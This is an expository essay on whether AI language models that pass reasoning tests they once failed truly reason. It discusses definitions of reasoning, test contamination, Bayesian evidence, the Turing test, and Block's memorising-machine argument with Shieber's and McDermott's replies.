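# Does an AI system reason once it passes the reasoning tests it used to fail?

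## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Language models are computer systems that learn from large amounts of text and then produce new text. People have argued over whether they can reason since the early ones began to write fluent prose, and much of the argument has relied on small test questions that one model fails and a later model passes.

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a test of OpenAI's model GPT-2 in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. He gave it the start of a sentence in which someone puts two trophies on a table, adds another, and is about to state the total. GPT-2 continued with "five trophies". For his post *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gave the same words to a newer version of GPT-3, the next model in the series, and it completed the sentence with "three".

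GPT-3 gave the right number, "three", where GPT-2 had given a wrong one, but the answer alone doesn't show what improved. Marcus had objected that GPT-2 was only predicting a number, which is "just not the same as inferring what has happened". GPT-3 may have worked out the total from the story, or it may only have become better at predicting which number people write after a sentence of that kind.

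### What the systems are

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections that each carry a numerical weight. Training adjusts the weights until the network is good at assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens so far. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", a trained model should give "be" a high probability. To write a paragraph, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Each run, called a *forward pass*, goes through a fixed number of layers. To turn the model into a chatbot, developers then train it further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers.

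A *reasoning model* is a language model given an extra round of training that teaches it to write intermediate text before it answers. That text is its *chain of thought*, or reasoning trace. In the trophy example, it might be "two, and one more, makes three", followed by the answer. These names more or less assume that the model reasons, which is in dispute. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) objects that researchers now apply the word "reasoning" to a format of output, regardless of the process that produced it. A separate question is the chain's *faithfulness*, meaning how far it reflects what actually produced the answer.

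A model's training objective alone doesn't settle whether it reasons. Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for the argument that a model only predicts words because it was trained to predict words. This argument mistakes the training objective for a complete description of what the system came to do, and it leaves out the later rounds of training, which have other aims. So people turn to tests. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with scoring rules, which lets developers compare systems. GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems, is a well-known example. A *reasoning test* is any task that its designers chose because they think nobody could do it reliably without reasoning.

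### Three definitions of reasoning

That last definition depends on what "reasoning" means, and Højer finds the word poorly defined. One survey of the field defines it as a process that uses evidence, arguments and logic, but later includes an "informal" kind that relies on intuition and common sense, which makes it hard to see what the term would exclude.

A slightly longer trophy problem separates the serious candidates. Two trophies stand on a table. Ann adds a third, then takes two away. How many are left on the table?

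On a behavioural definition, a system reasons if it reliably gives right answers to problems that need several steps. It should answer "one" here, and do as well with cups, larger numbers and longer stories. *Language and Thought* (2025) sets a standard of this sort, requiring a system to make reasonably good inferences consistently, across a wide range of the subjects people reason about, and in a way that goes beyond memorisation. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a *memorising machine*, which stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length and would pass any test of behaviour by looking up the answer. The requirement to go beyond memorisation excludes this machine, but it also means the definition is no longer purely about behaviour. Millière and Buckner point out that actual language models are not memorising machines in this literal sense, since they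 produce text that was absent from their training data and their capacity to memorise has limits.

Under a procedural definition, whether a system reasons depends on how it gets to "one". *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) treats reasoning as a search. The system computes a first state from the input x, s₁ = f₁(x), then a second state from the first, s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on. It stops at the first step k where a check H(x, sₖ) equals 1, which means it has reached the goal. The choice of each next step and the decision to stop must depend on the results of earlier steps, so taking several steps is not enough. With Ann's trophies, the states would be two, three and one, and the system would then stop. A longer story would take more steps. A system that always added once and subtracted once would get this story right, but it would not be reasoning by this definition,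 because its sequence of steps would be fixed in advance.

By this standard, the original pair of answers shows very little. GPT-3 answered "three" without writing any steps first, and a single forward pass can't carry out a search of open-ended length. Adding two and one hardly requires such a search. Writing out a chain of thought removes the limit, because each new pass can build on the steps already written.

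The inferential definition comes from philosophy and is stricter. Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012) starts from the fact that one thought can cause another without any inference. In his example, a habitual depressive thinks "I am having so much fun", and this routinely and directly causes him to think that there is so much suffering in the world. This is not inference, for Boghossian, because the depressive does not take his having fun to support the thought about suffering. Under Boghossian's *Taking Condition*, to infer is to take your premises to support your conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of that. A person who correctly says "one" has therefore inferred the number if she says it because she takes the story to settle it, but not if the story merely triggers the word.

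It is hard to say what taking one's premises to support a conclusion consists in. Boghossian considers whether it is a belief about the premises, an intuition, a readiness to cite the premises when asked, or the following of a rule, and he finds a difficulty with each. For example, applying a rule to a case seems to require an inference, which would make the rule-following account circular. Other philosophers require less. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, hold that rules in the architecture of a cognitive system are enough for an implicit kind of taking. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* drops taking altogether and requires only the right kind of causal dependence between a person's representations of premises and conclusion.

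A system can satisfy the behavioural definition, at least within one subject, without satisfying Boghossian's. A car's route planner reliably solves multi-step problems. It also satisfies the procedural definition, because it uses what it has found so far to choose which road to explore next and stops when it has a route. But nobody supposes that it takes the road lengths to support its conclusion, as Boghossian's definition requires.

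Language models can do far more than route planners, so their case needs an argument. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) offers one. Suppose a plate of lutefisk once made you sick, and you then learn that somebody had poisoned it. The smell will still turn your stomach, because the link between the smell and the sickness can be changed only by conditioning, not by reasons. That marks the link as an association rather than an inference. The paper then considers the ways of changing a language model. Further training on text resembles gradually weakening an association, and training on human ratings resembles reward and punishment. Chatting looks more like giving reasons, but a model's weights stay fixed during a chat. If the model has beliefs, they would be in the weights, so nothing a user types can become a belief on which it acts. The paper concludes that if language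 models think at all, they probably only associate.

The argument depends most on the step about chatting, which is also the easiest to doubt. If a user tells a current chatbot that Ann has brought one trophy back, its answer will change from one to two. Anyone who denies that the chatbot responded to a reason has to assume that nothing a system holds only for the length of a conversation can count as a belief. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that what models pick up within a conversation does not look much like associative learning. Still, the argument shows how little test scores can establish under the inferential definition. If inference requires beliefs and language models have none, they cannot infer, however well they score.

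The word "reasoning" on its own is best read as *reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps that support it*, which is loose enough to cover all three. *Imitation* then means producing the outputs of reasoning by some other process. Many people in the debate call this "faking", though a system can imitate reasoning without intending to deceive.

### How a test result can mislead

A *false positive* is a pass by a system that lacks the ability being tested. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. A psychologist showed that the horse was responding to small unconscious movements of the person asking. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, cites Clever Hans as a warning to people who test AI.

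A *false negative* is a test failure by a system that has the ability being tested. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander reports putting Marcus's questions to a five-year-old. If she had miscounted the trophies, few people would have concluded that she could not reason, because they would have supposed that she was bored or had misheard. Linguists have long distinguished *competence*, what a system is able to do, from *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who garbles a sentence when tired has a lapse of performance. Millière and Buckner call performance "defeasible evidence" for competence, meaning that it counts as evidence until something undermines it.

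Two things commonly weaken a pass as evidence of reasoning. One is a *shortcut*, a surface pattern in the test items that gives the right answer without the ability being tested. Some schoolchildren, for example, learn that the longest option in a multiple-choice question is usually correct. In an example Nwadike and colleagues give from a benchmark of common-sense questions, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the choices include a race track, the desert and "populated areas". A system can pick the right answer just by associating "people" with "populated".

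The other is *contamination*, the presence of test items, or close relatives of them, in the training data. The plain case is like a student who saw the exam paper the night before. A milder form is like a student who has worked through so many past papers that nothing on the exam is new. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model that has seen three problems of a certain type may have to reason its way through the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand can treat the next as routine. Alexander tried a similar question alongside Marcus's to check that OpenAI had not added the answer by hand, and he found no sign that it had. This is a sensible check for a planted answer, but it is much less useful for detecting the effect of a training set full of sums about apples and marbles, which would help with both questions. A *variant test* changes the names, numbers, wording or irrelevant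 details of an item and keeps the reasoning. The more it changes, the better it guards against contamination.

*Construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after, underlies all of these. For example, a mathematics exam written in difficult English partly measures skill in English. Similarly, the question about Sammy may be a fair test of word association but a poor test of reasoning.

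### Three claims about a pass

"GPT-3 passed, so what follows?" runs together three claims of very different strength.

The strongest claim is that passing proves reasoning. This would hold only if no system could pass without reasoning, and people have often been wrong about that, as they were with the route planner and the horse. A more modest claim is that passing creates a *presumption* of reasoning, a default belief that stands until specific evidence defeats it. The weakest claim is that passing only cancels the earlier evidence against reasoning. Marcus had argued from GPT-2's failures that systems of its type do not really follow what they are writing about. When a larger system of much the same type gets the answer right, that particular failure no longer shows a limit of the type, and the question is as open as it was before the test.

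A little probability shows what separates the three. Write R for "the system reasons". Then

odds of R after a pass = odds of R before × P(pass | R) / P(pass | not R).

Suppose the odds that a system reasons start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent, and a reasoner would pass nine times in ten. If a non-reasoner would pass one time in ten, the fraction is 9 and the probability rises to about 69 percent, which is a fair presumption that the system reasons. If a non-reasoner would also pass nine times in ten, the fraction is 1 and the pass adds no evidence. A pass would be proof only if a non-reasoner had no chance of passing. The strength of the evidence therefore depends mostly on how easily a system could pass without reasoning, which shortcuts and contamination affect.

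Alexander was careful to make only the weakest claim, though he is often read as making one of the stronger ones. In *My Bet* he imagines an upgrade of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that worked mostly by matching keywords. If a user said "Hello" in the middle of a long conversation, the original would greet the user again. ELIZA 2.0 would instead ask about the odd greeting. It would pass the test that the original failed, but it would still have nothing like human intelligence.

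### Four answers

Most people who have considered this question give one of four answers. Some presume that the models reason. *Language and Thought* holds that the conclusion that they perform inference "needs little argument" once it is clear that they are not parroting their training data. Others suspect imitation. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, attributes the better answers mainly to more data about how people string words together, and *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) holds that occasionally outperforming humans "is not proof of genuine reasoning ability". Nwadike and colleagues would judge the process, giving a right answer little weight until someone has examined the steps that led to it. The fourth answer, which Højer reports but does not share, is to judge only what the system can do and not worry about whether to call it "reasoning".

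Part of this disagreement is about definitions, and evidence could shift the rest. The presumption weakens if systems that pass a test fail it once a tester changes the names and numbers. If systems solve problems that nobody had solved before, they cannot be copying the answers. Judging the process is practical only if chains of thought are reasonably faithful, or if researchers can trace the computation inside the network. Judging by results works if success on one task predicts success on the next, which is far from obvious when the same system can produce a new proof and fail a child's riddle. How far to trust an impression that a machine is thinking also depends partly on how often people have had that impression of machines that were only matching keywords.

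## The case for presuming that a system which passes can reason

The case for this presumption starts from how people judge each other's reasoning. A teacher who hears a pupil work out how many trophies are left on the table, and then solve a harder problem of the same sort, concludes that the pupil can reason, even though she hasn't looked inside the pupil's head. If good answers are enough for her, it seems arbitrary to give them no weight when they come from a machine.

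### The polite convention

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) made this argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the Turing test. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, you could be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine. The same would apply to people, so two people could each believe that they think and the other does not. Turing wrote that people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing about this endlessly.

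Turing asked for less than proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* interprets him as being satisfied if people agreed that they might have as much reason to credit machines with thought as to credit each other. The same article holds that a machine would give us at least a prima facie reason to think it intelligent, which amounts to a presumption, if it survived many rounds with judges who knew that one of the two contestants was a machine. A claim about reasoning also requires less than Jefferson did, because a system can count trophies without feeling anything about them.

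Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) apply the same standard to current language models in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their tiers of evidence, which run from adequate conversation, through olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems, to revolutionary discoveries that few humans make. The researchers argue that the best models already meet the first two tiers, and that people judge each other's general intelligence in the same way.

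But people have more than answers to go on when they judge each other. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* objects that we accept other humans as thinkers because they are human, before they have answered anything. If a stranger says that two trophies and one more make five, you assume he is joking or wasn't listening. Each of us knows one human mind from the inside, and other people have the same kind of brain and had much the same kind of childhood. We are therefore almost certain that a stranger can reason, and his answers hardly change that. Because we start out much less sure about a machine, the same answers leave us less sure that it can reason.

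A system doesn't need a human-like brain to earn credit for intelligence through its behaviour. SelfAwarePatterns' *Why I still think Turing’s insight matters* (2025) gives the example of octopuses, which people consider intelligent because of what they do, although their nervous systems are very unlike ours. The example is less help with language models because, unlike octopuses, they learn from a vast written record of human reasoning, so their good answers could come from copying. But children also learn to reason partly by copying, so copying doesn't rule out reasoning. How strongly good answers count as evidence of reasoning depends on how well a system could do on the tests by copying or using some other trick.

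### Whether tricks could get through

In *Can Machines Think?*, an essay first published in 1985, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2004) argued that a machine would not get far with tricks. His argument relies on what he called a quick probe. Suppose you have a day to find out whether a city is great. You might check whether you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch a professional sports match and eat a certain elaborate French fish dish for lunch. None of these makes a city great, but a city that offers all of them on a day picked at random almost certainly has thousands of other things you didn't check.

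Conversation can be a quick probe of the same kind. Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine that had written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks why it didn't write "a spring day", and the machine answers that this wouldn't scan. He suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. He points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. These few questions test the machine's grasp of metre, compliments, weather and ordinary usage, and the examiner could have asked about anything else.

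A rough calculation shows why this freedom matters. Suppose a system's tricks cover 90 percent of the questions a judge might ask, and the judge picks 50 questions independently and at random. The chance that the tricks work on all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one percent, so a pass would be strong evidence. The memorising machine would still pass, which is why Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, adds a limit on the machine's size. The calculation also assumes that judges choose from the full range of questions. If most of them ask about the weather and the system's weak spots lie elsewhere, they could ask 500 questions and learn very little.

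Dennett made unrestricted questioning a condition. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a summary of Dennett's essay for an online discussion group, reports his conclusion that the original test is "plenty strong if well used" and his complaint that weakened versions are everywhere. Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* includes the same condition. When one character asks whether the judge may ask any question at all, another replies that this is the whole idea. Repetition also matters. Shieber's *Introduction* (2004) to a collection of papers on the test points out that a single round shows nothing, because the judge has to reject one player even when both are human.

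Dennett thought the Turing test was so hard that no computer was ever likely to pass it. In March 2025, however, judges in a Turing test picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, as Chen and colleagues report. Does his argument now commit us to saying that GPT-4.5 thinks? Judges who could see no difference would have picked it about half the time, so the signs these judges relied on must have misled them. This suggests that they paid more attention to the model's manner than to what it couldn't do. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) takes up a distinction that Dennett drew late in life between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". A few minutes of chat with an ordinary judge is much closer to friendly conversation. Rapaport thinks it more useful to ask whether any system has consistently passed many such tests with many different judges.

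Benchmarks, and short lists like the one with the trophy question, are even further from what Dennett had in mind, because the questions are fixed and developers can see them. His argument supports a strong presumption that a system can reason if hostile questioners have tried and failed to stump it with their own questions, but at best a weak one if the system has only scored well on a published list.

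### Moving the goalposts

Suppose a critic says no machine could do a certain task without reasoning, and then a machine does it. If the critic now decides the task never required reasoning, the machine's defenders will accuse him of changing the standard after the machine met it.

Turing made the same complaint in 1950, when he wrote that if you describe how a machine might do one of the things that machines supposedly can't do, people find the method "really rather base". *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) gives the later examples of chess, flawless conversation and translation, which would all have counted as unquestioned signs of intelligence until computers could do them. Chen and colleagues call hypotheses that shift with each new success "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

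Part of this complaint is simply correct, as a matter of probability. Write R again for "the system reasons". Then

P(R) = P(R | pass) × P(pass) + P(R | fail) × P(fail).

The probability you give before the test that the system reasons is a weighted average of the probabilities you would give after a pass and after a failure. If a failure would lower it, a pass has to raise it. So anyone who would count the wrong answer, "five trophies", as evidence against reasoning must count the right answer, "three", as at least some evidence for it.

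A pass may be very little evidence of reasoning, however. Suppose that a reasoner would pass 99 times in 100, that a non-reasoner would pass 90 times in 100, and that the probability that the system reasons starts at 20 percent. A failure cuts that probability to about 2 percent, while a pass raises it only to about 22 percent. A critic who has held this view all along can consistently treat failures as strong evidence and passes as very weak evidence. But a critic who had said that the task was impossible without reasoning put the non-reasoner's chance of passing near zero, and he can't now put it at 90 percent without explaining what he has learned.

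Sometimes there is a good reason to replace a test that a machine has passed, as there was with chess. Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat a grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it preferred writing poetry. IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion but couldn't even play checkers. By the procedural definition, Deep Blue did reason about chess, since it searched through possible moves and used the results. But its skill at chess did not bring the other abilities that people had expected to come with it. In Dennett's terms, chess turned out to be a bad quick probe, and people could find that out only by building a machine that played it well. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* allows for this more charitable reading, that new tests reflect a better understanding of what intelligence is.

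Another good reason to revise a test is that developers have started designing systems to pass it. *The flawed Turing test* argues that a pass would be impressive if somebody had built an AI to track rats across a city and then gave it a Turing test on a whim. A pass would be less impressive if the developers had designed the system for the test, just as a school inspector would be less impressed by pupils' answers on eighteenth-century France, number theory and Mozart's operas after learning that they had studied nothing else. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) adds that contamination is a problem, because a pass on a public benchmark may show only that the system "knew the answer key".

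Language models fall somewhere between the rat-tracker and the pupils. Nobody designed GPT-3 to count trophies, but the text it learned from is full of small sums. A critic who suspects that a system learned the answers from such text can reasonably ask it new questions, but has no good reason to ignore the results if it answers those correctly too.

In 2022, Gary Marcus offered to bet that, within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and a colleague would use new questions to find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Scott Alexander declined the bet that June on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, because he expected Marcus to find such failures. But he doubted that they would show what Marcus thought they did, since people make many mistakes of the same kind.

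### Logic built from pattern-matching

As Alexander understood him, Marcus argued roughly that anyone with a working model of the world would never make GPT's ridiculous mistakes, so GPT has no such model, and more data will only give it a better collection of word patterns. Alexander replied that the human brain also begins by predicting simple patterns. It then adds layers of abstraction to predict them better, and some of those layers eventually "cohere into something that looks like formal logic". If he is right, showing that a system matches patterns doesn't show that it can't reason, because human reasoning consists of pattern-matching too.

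His evidence was mostly about people reasoning badly. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old girl, who scored 73 percent, while GPT-3 scored 63 percent. He argued that she had all the parts of the brain that adults have and was running the same processes less well. He asked whether she had a model of the world, and he asked the same about dreamers, who accept absurd turns of events without noticing, and about adults who say that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

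The two percentages are weak evidence because they come from one child and a short list of questions, and a few lucky answers either way would reverse their order. Marcus had also picked questions he expected GPT to get wrong, so the list is a poor basis for comparing it with anyone. Even equal scores wouldn't show that the child and the model made mistakes for the same reasons. The comparison does refute the claim that mistakes like these prove the absence of a model of the world, because a single child who makes them is a counterexample.

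Alexander also quoted the Soviet psychologist A. R. Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears there are. The man said he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he hadn't seen. A peasant who was told that there are no camels in Germany and that a certain city is in Germany answered that a large city should have camels. Alexander concluded that people become good at such problems by absorbing a culture with a strong tradition of abstract thought.

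The transcripts are second-hand and lightly edited, and they allow another reading. The man with the bears went on to say that if someone of 60 or 80 had seen a white bear there and told him about it, "he could be believed". That is a sensible inference about testimony, so he seems to have been able to reason but declined to do it from premises he had no grounds to accept. Schools teach people to reason from such premises anyway. On this reading, the interviews show false negatives, people who can reason but fail a reasoning test, and they support Alexander's view that skill with formal puzzles is learned. They don't show that people build that skill out of pattern-matching, which his argument about GPT requires.

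He relied on biology for that part. When one area of the brain dies, another can usually take over its work, which suggests to him that the areas don't differ much in basic design. And the roughly five million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees seem long enough for evolution to enlarge the brain but not to produce a new kind. Marcus can accept all this and still deny the conclusion, because human reasoning may have grown out of pattern-matching with the help of something that language models lack, such as a body or a specialised structure that did evolve.

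Alexander wrote that he was "honestly close to 50-50" on whether more scale would turn pattern-matching into real modelling of the world, and he objected that Marcus treated the question as closed. He did not claim that passing a test proves reasoning, but his argument supports the presumption by making reasoning more plausible before any test is given. If pattern-matching can grow into reasoning, then a language model that passes is a more plausible reasoner than a horse or a lookup table would be.

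### Simulating a sum and simulating a storm

All the arguments so far treat a pass as evidence of an underlying ability. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that for some kinds of reasoning, the ability consists of the performance itself. They define reasoning as solving problems, or coming up with new information, through one's "own intellectual capacity", and hold that it can be "purely behavioral".

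Kempt and Lavie have reasoning models in mind. Developers train these on human-written worked solutions, then reward them for solutions that people prefer or that a program can check. The resulting model imitates someone thinking out loud, and sometimes finds an error and goes back. Kempt and Lavie grant that "stochastic parrots", Bender and colleagues' 2021 phrase for systems that string words together without understanding them, suited earlier language models. But a reasoning model, unlike a parrot, can use what it has just said. After writing "three trophies after Ann adds one", it can take two away from that three and get a number it didn't have before.

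They concede that this kind of reasoning is brittle, because one wrong step spoils everything after it, and because a model without common sense can mistake one problem for another that looks similar. They also call it fundamentally different from human reasoning at its best. But they add that most people don't reason that well, and that people often use methods they learned by copying and don't fully understand. Many people, for example, can do long division without being able to say why it works.

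Their definition requires a system to solve problems by its "own intellectual capacity", but they don't explain what that takes. If the right behaviour is enough for intellectual capacity, the memorising machine reasons, and if it isn't, reasoning isn't purely behavioural.

The usual objection to any claim that a simulation is the real thing is that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anybody wet. It comes from the philosopher John Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains and Programs*. Conscious Entities' *dancing pixies* (2009) answers that the example is loaded, because rain has to be made of water, and whether minds have to be made of anything in particular is the point in dispute. In *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, davidpreichert thinks the comparison is a fair reminder not to confuse a simulation with its object but settles nothing by itself. Both replies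 are about consciousness.

Reasoning looks more like arithmetic than like rain, which makes nothing wet when it is simulated. If a program simulates adding two and one, it gets three, the same answer anyone else gets. Likewise, if a program simulates a detective working through the evidence and works out who the murderer is, the police can use that conclusion to arrest him.

Even in arithmetic, though, the right output isn't enough. A printed multiplication table gives 144 for 12 times 12 without multiplying. A child who works it out on paper is multiplying, even if she has no idea why carrying works, because each line she writes depends on the one before. So "simulated reasoning" could mean two different things. If a model's written steps lead to its answer as the child's lines lead to hers, the model is reasoning, at least on the procedural definition. If it gets the answer some other way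 and writes steps that look right, it is only imitating reasoning. Boghossian's stricter definition leaves more room for the objection that simulated reasoning isn't reasoning, since the child takes her lines to support the result, and a program could perhaps reproduce every line without doing so.

Kempt and Lavie's claim is therefore most convincing for models whose written steps produce the answer. They themselves cite an experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which a model got the same result when meaningless filler replaced its written reasoning, so a readable chain of thought may not be what produced the answer.

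## The case that better results may be better imitation

A model that can write convincing steps without using them might also learn to give more convincing answers without learning to reason. People who suspect this usually argue that a program that can't reason can still fool some judges. When other judges notice a particular flaw, its programmers can fix that flaw without making the program able to reason, and it then fools more judges. They conclude that after enough fixes, a program might fool nearly everyone and still not reason.

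### Repairing one flaw and repairing them all

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block drew much the same conclusion from ELIZA, the keyword-matching chatbot. ELIZA was good at fooling people in short conversations, though Block considered it "totally without intelligence". He argued that people are so gullible that a more complex program with no more intelligence might fool almost any judge. How easily a program fools us also depends on how suspicious we are and how much we know about machines, and Block thought it silly to decide whether a machine thinks on that basis.

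In *My Bet*, Alexander imagined ELIZA 2.0, an upgrade that loses one of ELIZA's flaws, saying hello in mid-conversation, without becoming intelligent. He allowed that the flaw might disappear "organically", without anyone fixing it by hand. This matters because people tend to dismiss a hand-written fix as cheating but accept one that comes with a general improvement.

Alexander described a cycle in which critics name a task that supposedly requires true intelligence, a bigger pattern-matcher does it, and the critics move on to a slightly harder one. One would expect this cycle whether the models are learning to reason or only getting better at imitation.

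The argument's weak step is the one about repairs. ELIZA could stop greeting people in mid-conversation by counting the messages so far, which wouldn't help it understand them. A programmer could deal with Marcus's trophy question by storing the word "three". Perhaps every flaw has a similarly simple repair. But the conclusion requires one program with simple repairs for all the flaws that judges might find, and that doesn't follow, just as being able to memorise any one telephone number doesn't mean you could memorise all of them.

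### Block's memorising machine

Block then described a machine that in effect memorises all of them. He wanted an argument that didn't depend on gullible judges, so he supposed that somebody had defined exactly which replies in a conversation are sensible. His opponents could then define intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block's machine has that capacity, but he argued that it isn't intelligent.

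Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only so fast, and English has a finite number of words, so only a finite number of conversations could fit into the hour. A huge team of programmers lists every one in which the second speaker replies sensibly. To make the replies sound like one person, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They record the list on tape and give it to a very simple machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth. It continues like this until the hour is over.

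If the judge types the story of Ann's trophies, the machine might reply "One, dear", because a programmer wrote those words beneath the same story. If the judge adds that Ann has brought a trophy back, the machine finds a longer recorded conversation and replies "Two, then". It never adds or subtracts. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any cleverness in its replies is the programmers'.

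He compared the machine to a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves and plays them against the other. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so the quality of the games is no evidence that Jones is clever.

If Block is right about his machine, no behaviour in a test of limited length logically guarantees intelligence. A longer test makes no difference, because the programmers could in principle record longer conversations. His opponents also can't insist on a test with no limit, because no person would live long enough to pass it.

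The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami replied to Block in 2005 that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows its lack of intelligence. If so, Block's example supports a kind of behaviourism instead of refuting it. The machine's behaviour does have at least one odd gap, because replies recorded last year can't cover this morning's news. Block's answer was that a castaway who had heard no news for 25 years could still be intelligent.

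Block did not show that anyone could build the machine. By his own rough figures, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's test has room for about a hundred sentences. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition, which a single imaginary counterexample can refute.

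A forged banknote could match a real one atom for atom and still be a forgery, because a real note has to come from the central bank. But this possibility gives a shopkeeper no reason to refuse banknotes. Whether he should worry depends on how good and how common actual forgeries are.

### How long the machine could keep talking

Shieber accepts Block's point about logic, but in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) he asks how long a test a memorizing machine could pass if it had to obey the laws of physics.

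The answer depends on how fast the table of replies grows. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information, which is as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question. Shieber counts five letters to a word and 200 words to a minute, so speech carries about 16.7 bits per second. The number of different things a judge might say in t seconds is then roughly

2^(16.7 × t),

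and the table needs a reply for each of them. Every extra second of talk makes it about 100,000 times bigger.

| Seconds of talk | Replies the table needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁵ |
| 5 | about 10²⁵ |
| 10 | about 10⁵⁰ |
| 30 | about 10¹⁵⁰ |
| 60 | about 10³⁰¹ |

A solid ball of computer memory with a radius of one mile, holding a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre, would last for 5.6 seconds. Shieber also considers a memory as large as the universe, with one bit in each of the smallest volumes that physicists think could hold one. It would last for about 37 seconds, and less than a second longer in a universe ten times older. Even that figure is too high, because a signal would take billions of years to fetch a reply from the far side. If the replies have to arrive in time, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. It falls further, to about 18 seconds, if a region's surface area, rather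 than its volume, limits how much information it can hold.

In a blog post, *…“blockhead” argument…*, Shieber puts the limit at a few seconds at most. That figure fits a machine the size of the mile-radius ball better than one the size of the universe, but neither would get far into an hour-long test.

Block suggested that his machine might be physically possible if matter were infinitely divisible. A tape the size of a human head could then store unlimited information, and creatures the size of electrons might agree to do the recording. In his earlier paper, Shieber answered that the storage limit based on surface area applies however finely matter divides.

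These calculations rule out a machine that stores a reply to everything, but a system could still have stored replies to the questions a judge asks. Shieber's answer, like Dennett's quick probe, relies on a random sample of questions. If a system gives sensible replies to at least 75 out of 100 randomly chosen lines of questioning, you can be fairly sure that it could handle more than half of all the possible ones. By Shieber's formula, a system that could handle fewer than half would score this well less than about once in 500 tests. Storing half of all possible conversations is physically impossible, so a system that scores this well must be doing something other than looking up replies.

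An outsider who reads the transcript, though, can't tell whether the questions were random. Shieber points out that the transcript will look just as impressive if the tester kept to topics the system's programmers had prepared for. He also claims only that his argument answers Block's objection to the Turing test, and accepts that some other objection might still succeed.

### Where the replies would come from

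McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, asks how anyone could make the table. He estimates that a table for an hour's conversation would need about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than Block's figure, partly because he lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time.

McDermott argues that if people write the machine's replies, the judge is really talking to those people. If a hidden actor answered as Aunt Bertha, everyone would call it cheating. A crowd of actors could instead work one turn ahead, preparing a reply to everything the judge might say next, while a machine plays back whichever reply fits. The judge would still be talking to the actors, with a slight delay. The actors could work two turns ahead, then three, until they had prepared the whole hour in advance, and McDermott sees no point at which the judge would stop talking to them.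 Block had already compared his machine with a two-way radio, but he thought the two differed because his programmers, unlike a person at the other end of a radio, never hear the judge's questions. McDermott sees this difference as only a longer delay.

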